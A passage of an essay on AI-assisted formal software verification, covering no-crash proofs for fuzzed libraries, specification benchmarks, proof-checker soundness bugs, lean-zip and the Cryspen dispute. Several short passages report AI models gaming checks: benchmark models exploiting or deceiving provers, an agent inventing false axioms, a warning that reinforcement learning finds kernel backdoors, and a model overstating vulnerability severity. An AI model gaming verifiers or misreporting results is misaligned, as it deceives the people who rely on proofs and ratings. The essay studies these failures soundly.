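Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how valuable such a property can be. A client could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server returned the message along with whatever came after it in memory. According to Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* (2026), attackers could read 64 kilobytes at a time, as often as they liked, including passwords and private keys, and two-thirds of the web's encrypted traffic was exposed. The server read outside the message without crashing. A proof that it never does so would have ruled out Heartbleed, and the specification wouldn't have needed to mention encryption.

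### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described an attempt to prove properties like these for a large amount of existing code. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software.

To fuzz a library, somebody first has to write a small test program that passes random bytes to it, such as by giving them to an image decoder as if they were a picture. The fuzzer runs this program on as many inputs as it can and watches for crashes. Claude turned these test programs into specifications by requiring the same result for every input:

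for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally when run on x

Exiting normally means that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. (An assertion is a check that stops the program if something its programmer relied on turns out to be false.)

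Claude then wrote proofs about the compiled code for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and Rocq checked them. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, or entry points, in 123 libraries. Like the xv6 proof, which Nickolai Zeldovich also worked on, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But people have to trust a mathematical model of what each instruction does and how Linux responds to a program's requests.

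Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 750,000 lines for each entry point, or nearly half the length of the xv6 proof. Keles (2026) gives the total as a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which fuzzers had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news account of the project, describes several:

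- While decompressing data, a program could let a counter fall below zero and then write outside its memory. Suppose such a counter records how many bytes of space remain. If it holds 3 and the program subtracts 5, a 32-bit counter that can't store negative numbers wraps around to 4,294,967,294, and the program behaves as if it had four gigabytes of space.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only when it used more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers get through large numbers of inputs by keeping them small, so they would hardly ever try one like this.
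- A program read outside its permitted range after a particular sequence of operations on files.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let users get around a restriction on loading files.

Claude fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. But a proof that a program won't crash doesn't show that it still does its job. A program that does nothing also exits normally, just as a sorting function that always returns an empty list produces sorted output. A careless repair could stop an image decoder from crashing by making it reject every large picture, and the proof would still succeed.

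The guarantees also hold only under narrow conditions. The programs run on a single thread, so the proofs don't show what happens when a server uses a library for several requests at once. The programs are also statically linked, meaning one file contains all the library code they need. Many real programs load some of that code when they start, and a different version of it could behave differently. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors, and a proof about RISC-V code doesn't automatically apply to x86 code compiled from the same source.

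The restriction to RISC-V looks temporary. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover an x86 program on Linux from start to finish. x86 instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V's, but far more computers use x86.

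Coverage is a bigger limitation. Compared with the roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects and 7,000 entry points that Anthropic regularly tests its models on, the project covered about 12% of the libraries and 3% of the entry points. It shows that AI can prove this kind of property for many libraries that nobody wrote with verification in mind, but not that those libraries work correctly. Keles complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and someone who heard that an image library was "verified" could easily expect it to display images properly.

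### Equivalence with an existing program

An existing program can also serve as the specification for a new one:

for every input x, new(x) = old(x)

An equivalence proof suits programmers who want to make a program faster or translate it into another language, because they don't have to describe what the program is for. The engineer could also catch the careless repair of the image decoder by requiring a proof that the repaired version produces the same picture as the old one from every file that the old one decoded without an error.

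Theorem's *lf-lean* shows that specification can take little human judgement. AI produced 1,276 translations from Rocq to Lean, and a tool called rocq-dove automatically generated a correctness specification for each one, with no separate human decisions. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 3 person-months to write the translations and 2.5 person-years, ten times as long, to verify them. For work like this, the work of proving software correct explains the lack of verification much better than the difficulty of specifying it does.

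The reference can also be a published standard. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a proof that a small processor created by Microsoft performs the same memory operations as the official RISC-V specification, whatever instructions it receives. The researchers used a commercial hardware-verification tool, proving simple properties first and then using them to prove harder ones. Other makers of RISC-V processors can use the same specification, so they don't each have to write their own. Klaus and colleagues saved similar work when they verified Rust cryptography, because they took mathematical definitions from shared libraries.

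However, a program that behaves exactly like its predecessor has the same bugs. Axiom, a company that uses AI to write proofs, discusses a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that could have let someone create counterfeit coins. It went unnoticed through four years of testing and audits until an Anthropic model found it in 2026. If Zcash's developers had replaced the flawed code with a faster version and proved the two equivalent, the new version would have had the same flaw. Axiom instead compares production code with a separate formal reference, which it writes itself or takes from an independent authority. Somebody has to supply that reference, and the comparison can expose a flaw only if the reference doesn't share it.

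People also have to decide which differences between two versions of a program matter. A faster version shouldn't have to take as long as the original. But in cryptographic code, a change in timing can reveal a secret key, so it would be dangerous to always ignore timing. The AWS team had to make a similar but smaller decision when it found that its new authorization engine had dropped the milliseconds from dates.

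### Keeping users and components apart

Isolation properties restrict how one user or component can affect another. Suppose companies A and B keep their accounts on the same online service, and the service is run twice, with B doing the same things both times and A doing something different. If B sees the same results in both runs, whatever A does, then A can't alter B's accounts and B can't learn anything about A's. Computer scientists call this noninterference. Its definition includes nothing about invoices, tax or anything else the service does.

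Isolation between components also needs little specification. The engineers who rebuilt the software on Boeing's helicopter could stop the camera software from modifying the mission software without specifying what the camera software should do. They only had to specify which components could communicate.

Isolation takes little specification when the parties should have nothing to do with each other, but it takes more as they share more. If A sends B an invoice through the service, B's results depend on what A did, so strict noninterference no longer holds. The specification has to allow for that and for every other kind of sharing that users want. Some rules are easy to state. For example, visitors who haven't logged in shouldn't be able to change anything, except by creating an account. But companies will want different rules on whether an accountant who changes departments keeps access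 to last year's files, and some won't have thought about it.

### How much of the security problem is memory errors?

The case for guarantees that need little specification often rests on the claim that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure comes from Microsoft engineer Matt Miller, who reported in 2019 that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed in security updates each year. The next year, Google's Chrome team found about the same proportion among 912 serious security bugs in its browser.

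Both companies were counting known bugs in large products written mostly in C and C++. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* claims that most security vulnerabilities come from memory errors, but these figures don't show that for software in general. Languages such as Java and Python prevent most memory errors automatically. Google also reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. The proofs are therefore most valuable for old C and C++ code that nobody will rewrite.

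Even where the 70% figure is right, removing every memory error wouldn't prevent 70% of break-ins, because an attacker may need only one vulnerability. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered vulnerabilities, and each independently has a 70% chance of being a memory error. The chance that removing memory errors would eliminate all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Breaking in would still be harder, since on average only three vulnerabilities would remain, and attackers would lose memory errors, which are often especially useful because they can give control of the whole program.

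Wrong permissions are among the faults that would remain. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. In one project, a setting required clients to prove their identity with certificates. A second setting was supposed to delay that check but turned it off, and nobody noticed the conflict for 21 years. The program could run smoothly while letting in the wrong people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) mentions a flaw in macOS that could let a local user take ownership of certain files.

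The 25 projects also accepted 162 combinations of settings without documenting how the program should behave under them. This supports the specification argument, because a proof can't establish that the right people have access until somebody decides what those combinations should do.

A flawed protocol can also leak secrets while every program involved follows it correctly and never touches the wrong memory. To rule this out for the messaging app Signal, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026, *AlphaProof Code*) used AI agents to prove that its main code library has several security properties. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The guarantee also rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust, over five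 times the length of seL4's abstract specification. These properties took much more specification than a no-crash property does.

Other attacks exploit a requirement that was itself a mistake. In 2021, a security researcher discovered that an attacker could make Log4j, a popular Java library for recording messages, fetch and run code from an address inside a message. The attacker only had to get a program to record that message. The feature worked largely as its developers had designed it, and Java already prevented the kinds of memory errors that a no-crash proof rules out. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

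Some losses are not caused by faulty code. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* considers the roughly $3.5 billion that cryptocurrency users and companies lost in 2025. If 15% to 20% came from failures in the code, correct code could have saved $500 million to $700 million. That would justify a great deal of verification, but at least 80% of the losses would remain. Nethermind gives this estimate despite having an interest in making verification look worthwhile.

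### Safe for which callers?

A function can be safe in one program and dangerous in another. Suppose a function copies n bytes into a space with room for 100. It doesn't check n, because the only code that calls it has already rejected anything over 100. The whole program is provably safe. Years later, another programmer reuses the same function with a value of n that comes straight from the internet, and an attacker can now overwrite memory, even though the proof about the first program still holds.

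A fuzz test calls a library in one particular way, and the proofs for the 123 libraries show only that each library is safe when its test program uses it. An application might call the same functions in a different order, or call a function that the test never reaches.

Engineers can deal with part of this by giving each function a precondition, such as n ≤ 100, and proving that every caller satisfies it. This works well when one team controls all the code. But the team also has to decide on a threat model, which specifies which callers it trusts and what an attacker might control. Source code often doesn't contain that information.

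Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, often overstated the severity of vulnerabilities it rated. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares its ratings with later ones for 27 published vulnerabilities. The ratings differed for 14, and the model had overstated 13 of those. For example, it rated a real flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. The software's maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it, which the model's rating didn't reflect.

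Developers of a public software library can't know all the code that will call it. They can make every function check its arguments, which slows the library down, or publish preconditions and rely on other programmers to satisfy them.

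## Whether AI can write specifications, and who checks them

Anthropic could apply one rule to 123 libraries because hardly anyone wants a program to crash. A deeper guarantee, for example that a photo editor's undo command restores the previous picture, needs a rule written for that program. Language models can draft such rules quickly, but checking whether a draft expresses what people want is harder, because a proof assistant will accept any well-formed statement as something to prove.

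### From documents and code to a formula

Most programs come with clues about what they should do, such as a manual, comments, tests and function names. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that uses these clues to test Python libraries. It reads the code and documentation, infers properties that the functions should have, and checks each property on many generated inputs.

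Suppose a library has one function that compresses a file and another that decompresses it. Even if the manual never connects them, a model can guess from their names that

for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x

The agent tests a formula like this on a large sample of files, but the formula could also be the specification for a proof about all files. If some file breaks the rule, either the library has a bug or the model guessed the wrong rule. For example, a program that shrinks photographs by discarding detail breaks this rule even when it works correctly.

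It takes people a lot of time to tell these cases apart. Anthropic sent the project's highest-priority candidate bugs to three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each. It dropped any bug that even one expert doubted. The researchers then reviewed the remaining bugs themselves before reporting any.

Tests are also ambiguous. Suppose a shop's tests require a discounted price of 90 for an order of 100, and 180 for an order of 200. The rule could be ten percent off or 10 off for every full hundred. Both rules pass both tests, but an order of 150 costs 135 under the first and 140 under the second. A model can flag the ambiguity for a person to resolve, but it can't resolve it from the tests alone.

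Models can also infer rules about the order of events. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool in which a model wrote an invariant for etcd, a database that many groups of servers use to store their settings. A model checker found a sequence of events that violated the invariant, and the violation revealed a real bug that nobody had fixed. The tool's developer cautions that its prompts tell the model to look for bugs, and that the model must have seen etcd's code in training. A company's private stock-control system would probably be harder, because the model would never have read any discussion of it.

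### A specification that every program satisfies

The sorting function that returned an empty list satisfied a specification that was too weak. In the extreme case, a specification is vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. Many specifications have the form

for every input x, if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

where f is the program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Suppose a model writes a specification for bank withdrawals from two documents. One requires every withdrawal to be more than 0 and no more than the account's limit. The other is about closed accounts, and sets the limit at 0. The model carelessly combines them:

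if 0 < amount ≤ limit and limit = 0, then new balance = old balance − amount

No amount is both more than 0 and at most 0, so the precondition never holds. Every program therefore satisfies the specification, including one that sends the whole balance to a stranger. A very short proof shows this by assuming the precondition and deriving a contradiction. A proof checker accepts it because the reasoning is valid.

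An engineer can catch this mistake by asking for one example that satisfies the precondition. Postconditions can be vacuous too, as in "the new balance is either at most the old one or greater than it". The engineer can catch this by checking that the specification rejects an obviously wrong result. It's also necessary to check that it accepts correct results, because a specification that rejects everything would pass the wrong-result test.

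### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used this two-sided test in a benchmark called COINS. They gave six models 164 small programming problems, each with an English description and a correct Python program, and asked for a Rocq specification of each. Experts also wrote a specification for every problem, which took several person-weeks.

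One problem is to sort the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others where they are. For the input [9, 1, 5, 2], the correct output is [2, 1, 5, 9]. The experts' specification has three conditions: the output rearranges the input, the other elements stay in place, and the elements at every third position are in order. A model acting as the prover has to prove that these conditions hold for this example and hundreds of other correct ones. Problems have an average of 756 correct examples.

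To test whether the specifications reject wrong outputs, the researchers put small faults into the correct programs and collected ten wrong outputs per problem. One of these, [2, 1, 5, 2], keeps 1 and 5 in place and has the other elements in order, so only the first condition rules it out. A specification fails if the prover can show that it accepts a wrong output.

The last three columns below give the share of the 164 specifications for which the prover handled every correct example.

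| Model | Valid Rocq | Own specifications, Gemini as prover | Own specifications, same model as prover | Experts' specifications, same model as prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 15% | 7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

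With Gemini as the prover, every specification that passed the check on correct examples also passed the check on wrong ones, so the second column is also the final score.

Gemini's specifications passed on 46 problems (28%), almost as many as the experts' 50 (30%). The experts had reviewed one another's work, so they are unlikely to have failed to specify 114 simple problems. More probably, the prover failed to prove things that were true. Even a prover with a 99.9% chance of proving each example, independently of the others, would prove all 756 only 47% of the time. (The real prover's failures were less independent, because it reused its first proof as a guide for the rest.) The same GPT-5 specifications also scored half as much when GPT-5 replaced Gemini as the prover.

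The benchmark does allow one fair comparison between writing specifications and proving things about them. The last two columns use the same problems and the same prover, and differ only in who wrote the specification. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded roughly half as often when they had to use their own specifications. So writing specifications was a weakness, but Yang and colleagues found that the models usually failed by writing invalid Rocq, which a compiler reports immediately, and seldom by misunderstanding the problem.

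Opus 4.5's 15% here is not comparable to its 94% on VeruSAGE-Bench, which used a different language and different programs. On VeruSAGE-Bench it worked as an agent with access to the verifier, while the COINS prover had three attempts at each proof.

*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) tested 15 open models on 630 C programs. Each program contains an assertion, such as that a certain pointer is null at a certain line. The model has to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in ACSL, a specification language for C, until the tool Frama-C can prove the assertion. Somebody has already chosen the property to prove, so the model mainly writes the formal annotations the proof needs. This is one sense of writing specifications, but it has little to do with working out what people want. The most common failure was an incorrect loop invariant.

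Some answers counted as correct only because they exploited the prover or ignored constraints in the surrounding code. When Xu and colleagues excluded those answers, accuracy fell by about 20%. A vacuous precondition, like the bank's, can produce this kind of worthless success. Giving the models five attempts doubled their average success rate, but 32 attempts only tripled it. Letting models reason before answering sometimes helped more, and raised Qwen3-32B's five-attempt score from 6% to 27%.

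Both studies tested models that are now old or were never among the strongest, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do in late 2026. The studies also used small programs whose purpose was already settled. The models in COINS saw a correct program, which they could restate as a specification, but a model writing a specification for software with undiscovered bugs has no correct program to restate.

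### Inferring the rule that a program breaks

In December 2026, Anthropic published a test that comes closer to measuring whether AI can infer intentions. It used 21 known logic bugs, which violate rules that a program should follow but that often nobody has written down. According to Help Net Security, nine came from the database SQLite, eight from an image library and four from two compression tools.

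The model received the source code from before the repair. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs for each bug. It succeeded if any input produced a different result in the repaired program. In the blind version it had to work out which rule the code broke, while in the informed version the researchers told it.

Claude Mythos 5 tried four methods of finding the 21 bugs. When it reviewed the code as an agent, it found 11 blind and 20 informed. When it wrote informal correctness proofs, which are arguments in ordinary prose that the code obeys its rules, it found 8 blind and all 21 informed. With fuzzing, it found none blind and one informed. With symbolic execution, in which a tool follows the code using unknowns in place of actual values, it found none blind and 13 informed, but it found those 13 by reading the code, and the tool confirmed only two of them.

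The jump from 8 to 21 fits the specification argument, because it suggests that the model could reason about the code very well once it knew what the code was meant to do. Anthropic's researchers also say that forming the hypothesis from the source code alone remains a challenge.

However, besides supplying a missing intention, the hint revealed which of the database's thousands of rules the programmers had broken. Even someone who knew every rule would find the bug faster with that information, because they would know where to look. A fairer test of specification would give the model a long list of the program's rules without marking the broken one. If the model then found nearly all the bugs, the difficulty would lie in knowing the rules, but if it still found about half, much of the difficulty would lie in searching.

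Newer models are also much better at the blind task. Using code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement could come from memory, since the recent models recalled most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recognized, the three models found none, one and five respectively. Mythos 5.2 found 56% of those nine and 83% of the other 12. But Opus 4.5, which recalled no bugs, also did better on the other 12, finding four. Those 12 may have been easier, so memory probably explains only part of the gap between Mythos 5.2's two rates.

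For all 21 bugs, the maintainers had agreed that the old behaviour was wrong and changed it. The test therefore shows that AI can often recover intentions that people never wrote down. It can't show how a model would handle cases where developers disagree, such as the broken PDF files.

### Who reads the specification

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4, now run the verification company Proofcraft. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they warn that using AI to automate specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

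The danger is greatest when one model writes both the program and the specification. Suppose it misreads a requirement one time in twenty. If it writes both from the same reading, the error appears in both and the proof succeeds. If an independent author with the same error rate writes the specification, both will misread the requirement only one time in 400. An error by either will usually make the proof fail, unless both make the same one. Two copies of one model are not independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

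A person can break this link by reading the specification, but they must read the definitions as well as the final theorem. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents seven tiny Lean files that build successfully, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven contain misleading definitions that pass every automatic check, including a check by a second, separately written kernel. If a file changes what a symbol means, a valid theorem can mean something other than what it appears to mean, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice. Rute (2025), commenting on false results in a paper about AI-written Lean proofs, doubted that "real users are going to realize all the pitfalls."

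*Why Lean?* (2026) reports an estimate that 95% to 99% of a Lean development needs no human review, provided people trust Lean's checker and its mathematics library. If the same proportions held for a proof as long as the 1.6-million-line one for xv6, people would still have to read 16,000 to 80,000 lines. Those lines would also need the most thought, because they would contain the definitions and theorem statements.

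This human work limits how much faster AI can make a whole project. Nethermind's *formally verifying the security properties of intmax2* describes a project of about fourteen weeks on a cryptocurrency protocol. The team spent the first seven weeks putting the concepts of a research paper into Lean, which involved going back to the client with questions. Even if AI had done everything after that instantly, the project would still have taken seven weeks, half the actual time. For a larger speedup, AI would have to speed up the formalization and the conversations with the client.

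Ironwood, a new part of the cryptocurrency Zcash, is an example of this in which AI does much of the proving. After the flaw described earlier, Zcash's developers wanted a proof that nobody could create counterfeit coins undetected. In July 2026 they said AI had reduced verification work from years to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). They had not yet finished the proof when they gave details of it, and the price of Zcash rose by more than 12% that day.

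The security firm zkSecurity then spent three weeks auditing the formalization. Its *Audit Reports* page lists the audit under 4 September as "adversarial testing" of the verification. In *ZK/SEC Quarterly* (2026), the auditors explain that a machine-checked proof can't show whether the right thing was proved, whether its assumptions are reasonable, or how it relates to the software people run. When a proof takes weeks, a three-week audit is a large part of the total work. It also requires specialists, who are scarce for the same reasons as proof engineers.

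AI can do some of the checking by looking for inputs that satisfy a precondition, inventing wrong programs that the specification should reject, and explaining in plain language what a formula allows. A tool from Ji's thesis uses fuzzing to find gaps in specifications. People who can't read Rocq can also help by judging examples. A payroll clerk, for instance, could easily say whether a sample payslip is correct. Yang and colleagues' method needs only a description, the types of the inputs and outputs, and examples of right and wrong behaviour, with no reference program.

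But examples check a specification as tests check a program, so they can miss the unusual cases that made a proof attractive. Running the verified program can expose some of what they miss. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, a software testing company, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the verified code with its own tests.

### Would such an AI make proof pointless?

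If an AI could infer everything people want from a program, including what they would decide about cases they have never considered, it could apparently write the program correctly without anyone needing a specification or a proof. If this is right, an AI good enough to make verification universal would also make it unnecessary.

One problem with this argument is that knowing what a program should do doesn't prevent slips in writing it. The seL4 team knew what its kernel was for, and verification still exposed 144 defects. An AI might make far fewer slips, but even at one fault in every 10,000 lines, a million-line program would contain 100. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a blockchain that accepts transactions before executing them. Its engineers proved that every accepted transaction can still pay its fees when its turn comes. The rules let some accounts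 draw on a reserve, depending on their recent activity, so a reviewer has to consider a great many sequences of events, all of which the proof covers.

Still, an AI that understood intentions perfectly might be just as careful with code, but people would have to trust that it was. A proof lets them rely on a program without trusting whoever wrote it, and there are good reasons not to trust today's models completely. CryptoProver's agent invented false axioms, and some of the LiveFMBench models deceived the prover. Axiom has people review the specification and the translation of the program into Lean. Lean then checks the proofs without experts, and a separate tool checks that the AI hasn't altered the theorem.

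FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, applies the same idea to AI services. A company that sells access to a language model could secretly send some requests to a cheaper one. FlashProve produces a cryptographic certificate showing that a particular model generated a given reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A customer can check the certificate in about 17 seconds without trusting the company, though producing it takes roughly 72 times the computation of an ordinary reply. The developers used Lean to prove that the method is sound, but they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

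The reply about trust therefore works only if people can understand what the AI has proved. Fast code for multiplying two numbers is hard to read, but its specification takes one line, so a proof greatly reduces how much the reader has to trust the code. A full specification of a payroll system might be as long as the program and no easier to follow. If an AI wrote both, a customer who couldn't check the specification would have to trust the AI's understanding of what the customer wanted, and the proof would protect only against coding mistakes. For that kind of software, the redundancy argument is mostly right about full specifications but much weaker for short properties. A customer can understand the rule that no other company may see its payroll, and can demand a proof of it from an AI they don't trust at all.

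## Faults that a correct proof leaves open

A customer who accepts a proof from an AI they don't trust still depends on everything the proof assumes. For a running system, the guarantee has this form:

if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then the system satisfies S

Here S is the specification, and the A's are assumptions about the compiler, the processor and other parts of the trusted base, including any unverified code that the program calls. Unlike a false assumption, a bug in the proof checker can lead people to believe a statement that is false.

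### When the checker is wrong

*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), release notes from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a bug in Lean's kernel. The kernel skipped its usual check on parameters that a definition listed but never used. A malicious program could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so the same method could prove any theorem.

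Lean's independent kernels are unlikely to share a bug, but a false proof can exploit a different bug in each. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited two unrelated bugs to pass both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Checking a proof with several kernels protects well against honest mistakes, which would have to trigger both bugs by accident, but less well against someone who searches for both. An AI could search for them without anyone intending it to, if its training rewards every accepted proof. *Why Lean?* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding such backdoors.

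Some proofs also rely on the compiler. Lean can calculate a result by working through a function's definition, or it can compile the function, run it and add the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely large starting position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same extract was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked properly, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

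Verification also assumes that solvers and translators work correctly. In *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, the company TBTL reports finding a misplaced overflow check in the SMT solver cvc5 that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. AWS uses verified Lean code to protect people's privacy in data analysis, but it turns that code into the program it runs with a custom tool instead of Lean's compiler. Users therefore have to trust that tool, according to a talk by the Lean FRO (2026).

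### lean-zip

zlib is a C library that compresses data without losing any of it, and a huge number of programs include it. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, had Claude produce a verified version, lean-zip, with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the compression format and ran the C library's tests on it. Then it stated and proved theorems about the code, and it began a faster version to prove equivalent to the first. The main theorem was:

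for every file x smaller than 1 GB and every compression level k, decompress(compress(x, k)) = x

The 1 GB limit arose because Claude's proof capped the calculation at a fixed number of steps, which Claude had chosen to be enough for files of that size. By June 2026 the Lean FRO was presenting a version in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers every file within that limit.

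This theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover an attacker's file, which would be one that lean-zip would never produce. The theorem would also be true if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged. Claude also proved other properties of the compression code, but none about the module that opens ZIP archives.

The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes attacking lean-zip with another Claude agent. He first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totalling 105 million executions, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two bugs.

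One fault was in the archive module, which read the size of the compressed data from a ZIP file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but a 64-bit number returns to zero when it reaches 2^64. If a ZIP header claimed a size of 2^64 − 1, the calculation went

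(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 released until then had this bug. *Why Lean?* had said its audience needed to trust only the small kernel. That is roughly right for checking whether the theorem is true, but anyone who runs lean-zip must also trust the runtime.

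Checking the claimed size in the archive module would have stopped both attacks, although the runtime bug would still have threatened other Lean programs. The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is also weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems. Lean's language rules out most such errors even without proofs, and the fuzzers were mainly looking for crashes and memory errors.

### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

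In October 2025 the messaging app Signal announced a new protocol meant to resist quantum computers. Its implementation of ML-KEM, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret key, came from libcrux, a Rust library by the company Cryspen. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Bhargavan (2025), Cryspen's chief research scientist, described this implementation as formally verified to be correct and free of crashes.

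A month later, somebody reported that libcrux produced wrong results on certain processors. An advisory in GitLab's database lists incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures among the effects. The fault was in unverified code that replaced a missing processor instruction. Bhargavan had written it himself, and the newer machines he tested on never ran it.

Nadim Kobeissi of the security firm Symbolic Software then began auditing Cryspen's libraries, and published several more vulnerabilities in February 2026. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied that bugs tend to appear in the unverified code around a verified core, that libcrux was an unfinished library, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code." Symbolic Software answered with three that it placed in the verified part. By June, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, had a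 total of 13 for the two libraries he studied:

| Where the fault was | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code | 9 | The processor bug; a message counter that returns to zero; a missing check on public keys |
| Specifications and proofs | 4 | A wrong constant; a missing step in encryption; a false lemma; a wrong rule for multiplication |
| Code with a completed proof against a correct specification | 0 | |

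A fault in unverified code can be serious, as the message counter in the hpke-rs library shows. The library gives each encrypted message a number that it must never use twice with the same key. It counted messages in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the count silently restarted from zero. With one common cipher, an attacker could then forge messages.

The wrong constant was in the specification of ML-KEM. The method shortens some numbers to d bits and later restores them. To restore y, it rounds 3329y/2^d to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so the calculation has to add half the divisor first:

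restored value = ⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

When restoring a shortened number, Cryspen's specification mistakenly added 1664 (half of 3329), the constant for shortening one. With d = 1, it restores 0 as 832 instead of 0. The Rust code used the right constant, so an attempt to prove that the code matched the specification would have failed. Nobody noticed the mismatch because Cryspen's build settings made F-star accept the relevant module without checking it.

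The false lemma went unnoticed for a similar reason. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, always fit in one bit. The build settings skipped slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that checked them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the lemma's module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code "must reverify all the code before being merged," but the build files that Symbolic Software quotes contradict this for the skipped modules.

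Bhargavan's statement about verified code may be right if it covers only the Rust code that runs, but it is wrong if it includes the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's stronger charge, that Cryspen claimed proofs nobody had checked, is well supported. But it is not evidence against verification itself, because F-star would have rejected the false lemma if someone had run the check. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but AWS was clearer about what it had proved and ran the proofs automatically.

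The two sides also quarrelled over conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account, and later adopted the same fixes under the chief executive's name. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the faults. Bhargavan later said "we did not do great with these advisories," according to a commentator's blog post, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

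### A proof about a model of the system

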